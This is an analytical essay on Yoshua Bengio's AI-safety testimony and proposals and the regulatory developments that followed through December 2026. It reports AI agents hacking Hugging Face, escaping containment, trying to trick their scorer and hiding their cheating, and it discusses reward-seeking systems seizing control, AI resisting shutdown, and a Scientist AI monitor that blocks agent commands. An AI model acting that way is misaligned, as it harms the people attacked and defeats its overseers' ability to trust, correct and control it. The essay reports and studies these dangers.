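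In his answers on foreign policy, Bengio said that every country should follow basic safety rules, and that the United States should first agree on them with China. He said work on countermeasures should involve only allies, and some of it should be secret. He suggested starting this work with the G7 group of rich democracies or Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

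Nine days later, in his advice to the US government's AI committee, Bengio called talks with China the "immediate and primary action". He wanted the two countries to promise not to use powerful AI for military attacks or to destabilise each other's governments and economies. Other countries would join later, and poorer ones would get a share of AI's benefits in return for signing.

### Could regulation cut the risk by a factor of 100?

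Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures against out-of-control AI were within human reach. Bengio estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely. If the risk without regulation were, say, 10 per cent, it would fall to 0.1 per cent. He added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially because bad actors ignore rules.

Bengio attributed the number to "my calculations" but did not present any, and nobody asked for them. The closest thing to a basis is a remark in his June FAQ that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much.

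In a simplified example, 10,000 groups have access, each is equally likely to cause a disaster, and the total risk is 10 per cent. If only ten groups keep their access, the risk falls to about 0.01 per cent.

But the companies most likely to keep their licences are building the most powerful systems, which are also the most likely to escape control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which would surely have had a licence. Restricting access therefore protects better against terrorists than against accidents at leading companies, and preventing those accidents requires other rules.

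The rules also can't reach criminals, secret military projects or uncooperative countries. If these account for 5 per cent of the original risk, even perfect regulation of everyone else would reduce the total only by a factor of 20, from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To reduce it by a factor of 100, they would have to account for no more than 1 per cent of the original risk. That seems very optimistic, especially since Bengio's case for countermeasures depends on such groups being a serious threat.

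Bengio doesn't seem to have been committed to the factor of 100. A month later he told TIME that if people could reduce the probability of bad outcomes "by a factor of 10, well, let's do it". The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* quotes another interview, in which he described reducing the probability of a catastrophe as equivalent to delaying it. The factor of 100 is best read as a claim that regulation could help a great deal. A much smaller reduction, such as from 10 per cent to 5, would still justify regulation.

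### Licences and open-weight release

Bengio's proposals for licences and for limits on open-weight release (publishing a trained model's parameters) drew the most opposition. At the hearing, he called for an end to releases of large pretrained models as an "immediate fix" for election disinformation. He said that training such a model might cost a hundred million dollars, but that adapting a published one is very cheap.

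Critics feared that these rules would give a few large firms control of the technology. Two weeks before the hearing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or backfire by concentrating power. Howard argued that society needs wide access to the tools to defend itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* calls the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. It recommends that a diverse mix of academics, companies and non-profits build and evaluate the best models, but accepts that open models need some guardrails.

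Another objection to licensing is that it would be unenforceable. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* points out that governments license radio frequencies, which are scarce, whereas anyone can download an open AI model. A licence requirement might discourage a start-up or a university and still do nothing about a criminal who already has the model.

Bengio took the worry about concentrated power seriously, and in the September essay he acknowledged that licensing and limits on open release could harm democracy. To address this, he proposed in the testimony that a "substantial fraction" of licensed organisations should have to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the public good. This is the weakest part of the plan, because he didn't say how large the fraction should be or who would enforce the duty, and spreading the benefits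 of a technology doesn't mean sharing control of it. In December he proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would deal with control more directly but cost much more.

Bengio told the senators that he had supported open source for his whole career and wanted to restrict the release of only a "tiny minority" of code. That is a tiny share of all software, but the models he wanted to restrict are the ones that researchers and small companies most want. He also repeated Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs. He assumed that the two were comparable, which he needed to show. Language models have many harmless uses, and nobody had demonstrated that the open models of 2023 were nearly as dangerous as nuclear bombs. Even Amodei, who sold access to a closed model and stood to gain from limits on open ones, said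 that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited".

Amodei also gave the best argument for caution, that a release can't be undone. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model, but it can do none of this once people have their own copies. People can also remove a released model's safeguards. In the December statement, Bengio noted that doing this to Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, took little effort and a few hundred dollars.

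Secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) note that openness lets outsiders check AI systems, although large companies can use it to entrench themselves and foreign rivals can use it to save years of work. They consider it a dangerous oversimplification to treat the choice as "open" or "closed".

Bengio's December position is more convincing than the one he took at the hearing. In December, he proposed that a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether a frontier model can be released. Most open models would be unaffected, and the government would review the few releases where a mistake would be permanent. The regulator would still need reliable tests of how dangerous a model is, and Amodei told the senators that the science of testing for this was in its infancy.

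### Could the secret laboratories start an arms race?

The laboratories Bengio proposed were meant to prevent an arms race, but they could easily contribute to one. He wrote in the September essay that defensive systems would have to be more intelligent than a rogue AI to defeat it. The laboratories would therefore have to advance AI, and he wanted them to keep their progress secret. Anyone outside the alliance would see a group of American allies secretly building the most powerful AI in the world, in close cooperation with their national security agencies. China, the country Bengio most wanted an agreement with, would have good reason to respond with a secret programme of its own.

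Bengio suggested several protections against this danger. The laboratories' rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. They would be non-profit, because investors would push for growth over safety. They would also be independent of any one government, because governments might want the technology for themselves. They would share useful discoveries in fields such as medicine with everyone.

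These rules would help keep the laboratories honest but would do much less to reassure rival countries. Outsiders can't check a promise about classified work, and letting in inspectors from those countries would undermine the secrecy. A government could also break its promise in an emergency, when having the best AI would matter most.

Bengio's other safeguard was to have several laboratories at the same level of capability. If one lost control of its system, he reasoned, there would be several good systems at least as capable to counter it. But if the laboratories share their methods, a flaw that turns one system against its makers could well be present in the others. Having more laboratories also creates more places where someone could steal a dangerous system.

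Bengio told the senators that this work needed care "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve". In December he went further, warning that governments must not start a race without progress on controlling AI. It would therefore make sense to begin with measures that don't require superhuman AI and threaten nobody. Governments could immediately start work on better detection of new pathogens, stronger cybersecurity and checks on DNA orders, all of which he had suggested in the June FAQ. They could wait to build superhuman AI defenders until someone knows how to control them.

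## What became of the proposals, and what did Bengio do next?

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of Bengio's main proposals. The binding rules for frontier models came from the European Union and three American states, and they were milder than the licences and bans he had asked for.

| What Bengio asked for in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for highly capable systems | Two senators proposed them in September 2023 | Absent |
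| Independent audits | Leading US companies promised them in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Registration of very large training runs | One US president required reports and the next revoked the order | Absent in federal law |
| Safety documentation and incident reports | The EU, California, New York and Illinois require them | Binding there |
| A single US agency for AI | Congress has not created one | Absent |
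| A treaty and a UN agency | Countries are still talking | Absent |
| Large public spending on safety research | Several governments pay for some | Far below the request |
| A network of laboratories for countermeasures | No group of countries has built one | Absent |

### From licences to testing

Six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would license and audit companies building the most powerful models, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework was only an outline, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

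President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had more immediate force. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share their safety test results. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Bengio called this an important first step but noted that the order "does not impose controls". A company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

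In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, S.2938, which proposed compulsory testing instead of licences. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. Companies would have to take part before deploying a system, but the system wouldn't have to pass.

The states moved faster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks (a company's published plans for managing serious risks) and incident reporting. It argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable answer to the uncertainty Bengio described. But a company might satisfy much of a transparency law by honestly publishing an inadequate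 plan, which is why he wanted proof of safety as well.

### The bills of 2026

Congress became much more active in September 2026, after AI company employees publicly warned about their own products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, citing the recent hacking by AI agents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill at a 30 September hearing, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

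Several other bills covered parts of Bengio's list. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Four senators from both parties proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

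The most ambitious proposal was a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Reuters obtained from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

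This comes close to what Bengio wanted, but there is an important difference in who bears the burden of proof. The draft seems to let a company release a model unless the government steps in. In December 2023 Bengio had advised against leaving the government to find the problems, arguing that companies would invest much more in safety if they had to prove it before proceeding. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators discussed a partial remedy, letting the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

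The draft would also override state AI laws. If the federal duty turned out to be weak, Congress would have removed the only binding American rules and put little in their place. None of this was close to a vote. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

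On 29 September, Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a separate AI safety bill from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any single senator can refuse (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). The failure therefore doesn't show how many senators supported the bill.

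The same day, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to. The auditors would be checking a company's own controls, a much narrower job than deciding whether its AI is safe. Blumenthal complained in 2023 that nobody could enforce the White House commitments of that summer, and his complaint applies equally to this accord.

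OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. That may have been a good decision, but the company made it alone, and Bengio had wanted a regulator to have the final say on dangerous models.

The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation, though perhaps not by much. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate, promised to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and to make them liable for the risks they create. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance AI on their own.

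Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump, who dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a "HOAX" in September, could veto any bill that passed. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, including Hawley and Blumenthal's.

### Other countries and the United Nations

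The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the proposed Canadian law that Bengio recommended to the senators as a model, never came into force. It was part of a larger bill that lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament.

The British AI taskforce, which Bengio had also praised, did much better. He joined its advisory board in September 2023, and two months later the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute gave Britain a public team of researchers who could test frontier models. But it was set up as a research body without regulatory powers, so it depended on companies for access and could not stop a release.

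The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The law uses training compute to identify these models, much as Bengio had suggested for registration. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code of practice companies can use to show they are complying.

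The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect laboratories or punish anyone. The Security Council discussed the rogue agents in September 2026. In November, Al Jazeera reported, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight.

The United States and China, the two countries Bengio most wanted to see negotiate, agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does little to prevent the accident itself. Trump soon made clear that he wanted no closer cooperation. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, reasoning that America was ahead.

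Bengio's historical comparison isn't encouraging either. In October 2026 he recalled the 1946 American offer to place atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, his model for a UN agency on AI, was founded only in 1957, when three countries already had nuclear weapons.

### Did the testimony influence any of this?

Several of these measures resemble Bengio's proposals, but that is weak evidence that he caused them. Blumenthal had listed licensing and independent audits in his opening remarks at the hearing, before Bengio spoke. Altman had suggested a licensing agency to the same subcommittee two months earlier. The off switch wasn't originally Bengio's idea either. He introduced it in December 2023 with the words "it has been proposed".

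Bengio's more distinctive requests are a better test of his influence. He wanted spending on safety to match spending on capabilities, secure multinational laboratories to build countermeasures, and possibly a ban on some training methods. Governments have adopted none of these. They have made more progress on safety plans and incident reports, which had many other supporters and which some companies had already accepted.

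The timing of the 2026 bills also suggests other causes. Solender reports that several new efforts appeared within a week of the employees' warnings, and Hawley and Blumenthal based their appeal on the hacking incidents. Bengio may have had a slower influence, by making it respectable for a senator to worry about losing control of AI. This is plausible because a Turing Award winner is hard to dismiss as a crank, but the same is true of Hinton, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

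Bengio's influence is easier to see where he had a formal role, as in the EU code and, most clearly, the International AI Safety Report. He has chaired the report since governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Chairing it lets Bengio influence what governments know, but gives him no authority over their decisions. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps countries that disagree about regulation to support it.

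### The December 2023 statement

Bengio returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023 for one of the closed forums on AI that Schumer organised. His written statement was shorter than his July testimony. His main demand was that developers prove a potentially catastrophic system safe before fully training it, as well as before deploying it.

Showing that a model is safe before training it matters because some of the danger could arise before release, as it did in the July 2026 attack. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer would have to argue from smaller models, the training method and its containment plans, and someone would have to decide when that argument was good enough. Bengio asked for "appropriate scientific evidence" but didn't say what would count.

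He also described a slower way of losing control. If one bank lets AI approve loans in seconds while its competitor pays people to check every decision, the first bank will be cheaper and faster, and the second will come under pressure to drop the checks. If the same thing happens in companies, governments and armies, people could gradually give up control without any machine seizing it. Regulators would find this hard to stop with an off switch, because society would by then depend on the systems.

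In another passage, Bengio warned that a system trained with rewards might come to treat the reward as its goal, and take control from its operators to give itself that reward. The warning now looks prescient, because the agents' attempt to trick their scorer in July 2026 was a limited version of this behavior. Bengio was also franker about uncertainty than in his July 2023 testimony. He wrote that there is a limit to how confident people can be about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory.

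After the forums, Schumer and three colleagues released a policy roadmap in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation and left most of the regulation to Senate committees.

### LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million in donations. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. The design is an attempt to avoid a problem he had described to the senators, that a machine with almost any goal might resist being switched off.

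One use of Scientist AI would be to supervise AI agents made by other companies. For instance, before an agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm. If the estimate were above a set limit, such as 1 per cent, the command would not run. If Scientist AI really had no goals, it would have no reason to help the agent cheat.

Scientist AI may arrive too late. A supervisor has to understand what an agent is doing, so LawZero can't stay far behind the companies whose agents it hopes to supervise. Those companies also have a strong commercial reason to sell agents, and they would have to choose, or be forced, to accept a supervisor that sometimes blocks what those agents do. Even if LawZero succeeds, someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve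 a goal and then carries out that action.

LawZero also has far less money than the leading AI companies, which makes the timing worse. In October 2026 Bengio announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. This is a lot for a young non-profit, and striking from Canada after its AI law had lapsed. But Rugaber and colleagues put the leading companies' spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that figure were only $200 billion, LawZero's public funding would be about a tenth of 1 per cent of it, and Bengio had asked in 2023 for equal spending. He says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more, and acknowledges that it is short of time and people.

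LawZero is also a single organisation rather than the network of laboratories he proposed to the senators, so it lacks the protection he hoped to get from independent groups trying different ideas. But a non-profit trying to build AI without goals looks much less threatening to China than a secret alliance building superhuman defenders.

### From the Senate to the Security Council

Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* repeats much of his Senate testimony. He still wanted licences, independent scrutiny and international agreements, and still compared AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. In July 2023 he had asked for a documented safety analysis before training. He now asked for proof of safety at that stage, a stronger demand he had been making since December 2023.

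The main addition was compulsory liability insurance. If an insurer thinks a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, it must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. A company that halves the risk could save $5 million a year. Insurance would reward safety without requiring a regulator to specify every precaution.

Insurance works best for accidents of moderate size. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and if humanity lost control of its future, there might be no survivors to compensate. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst case. Insurance could help prevent another attack like the one in July, but it can't replace rules against the disasters Bengio fears most.

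Insurance also depends on courts being willing to hold AI companies responsible, and on this Congress was moving in his direction. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). At the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that some criminal laws require proof of intent, which is a problem when a machine does the hacking. He preferred strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

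Bengio's speech did not mention his 2023 proposals for secret laboratories, defensive superhuman AI or limits on open-weight release. He talked instead about making AI "safe by design". He called the dangers "real and imminent", and rather than relying on thought experiments, he could now describe agents that had escaped containment and hidden their cheating.

### The call to leave

Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) addressed the people building the systems in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he no longer expected governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation. This was a significant change from 2023, when his whole plan depended on governments.

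Bengio argued that safety teams inside these companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A researcher who fixes a model's most obvious faults may help the company release it sooner. He also rejected two common excuses for racing: that China must not get there first, and that each company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He wrote that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build such AI safely.

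He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who stay at the company out of "almost resignation". They believe the race will happen anyway, so they focus on making their part of it as safe as possible. If enough of them left together, the race might not happen in the same way, but a person who leaves alone can't count on that.

The strongest reason to stay is that a company can replace a safety researcher with someone who cares less, and the model will come out on roughly the same date. Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can also object before a release and warn outsiders. The warnings that stirred Congress in September came from current as well as former employees, so speaking out doesn't always require resigning.

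The choice depends heavily on the job. Someone whose work mainly makes the next model more capable or easier to sell can say little in reply to Bengio's letter. It is much less clear that Bengio should want the people who monitor agents inside the companies to leave. OpenAI was already slow to trace the July attack to its own agents, and it might have taken longer with fewer careful people watching.
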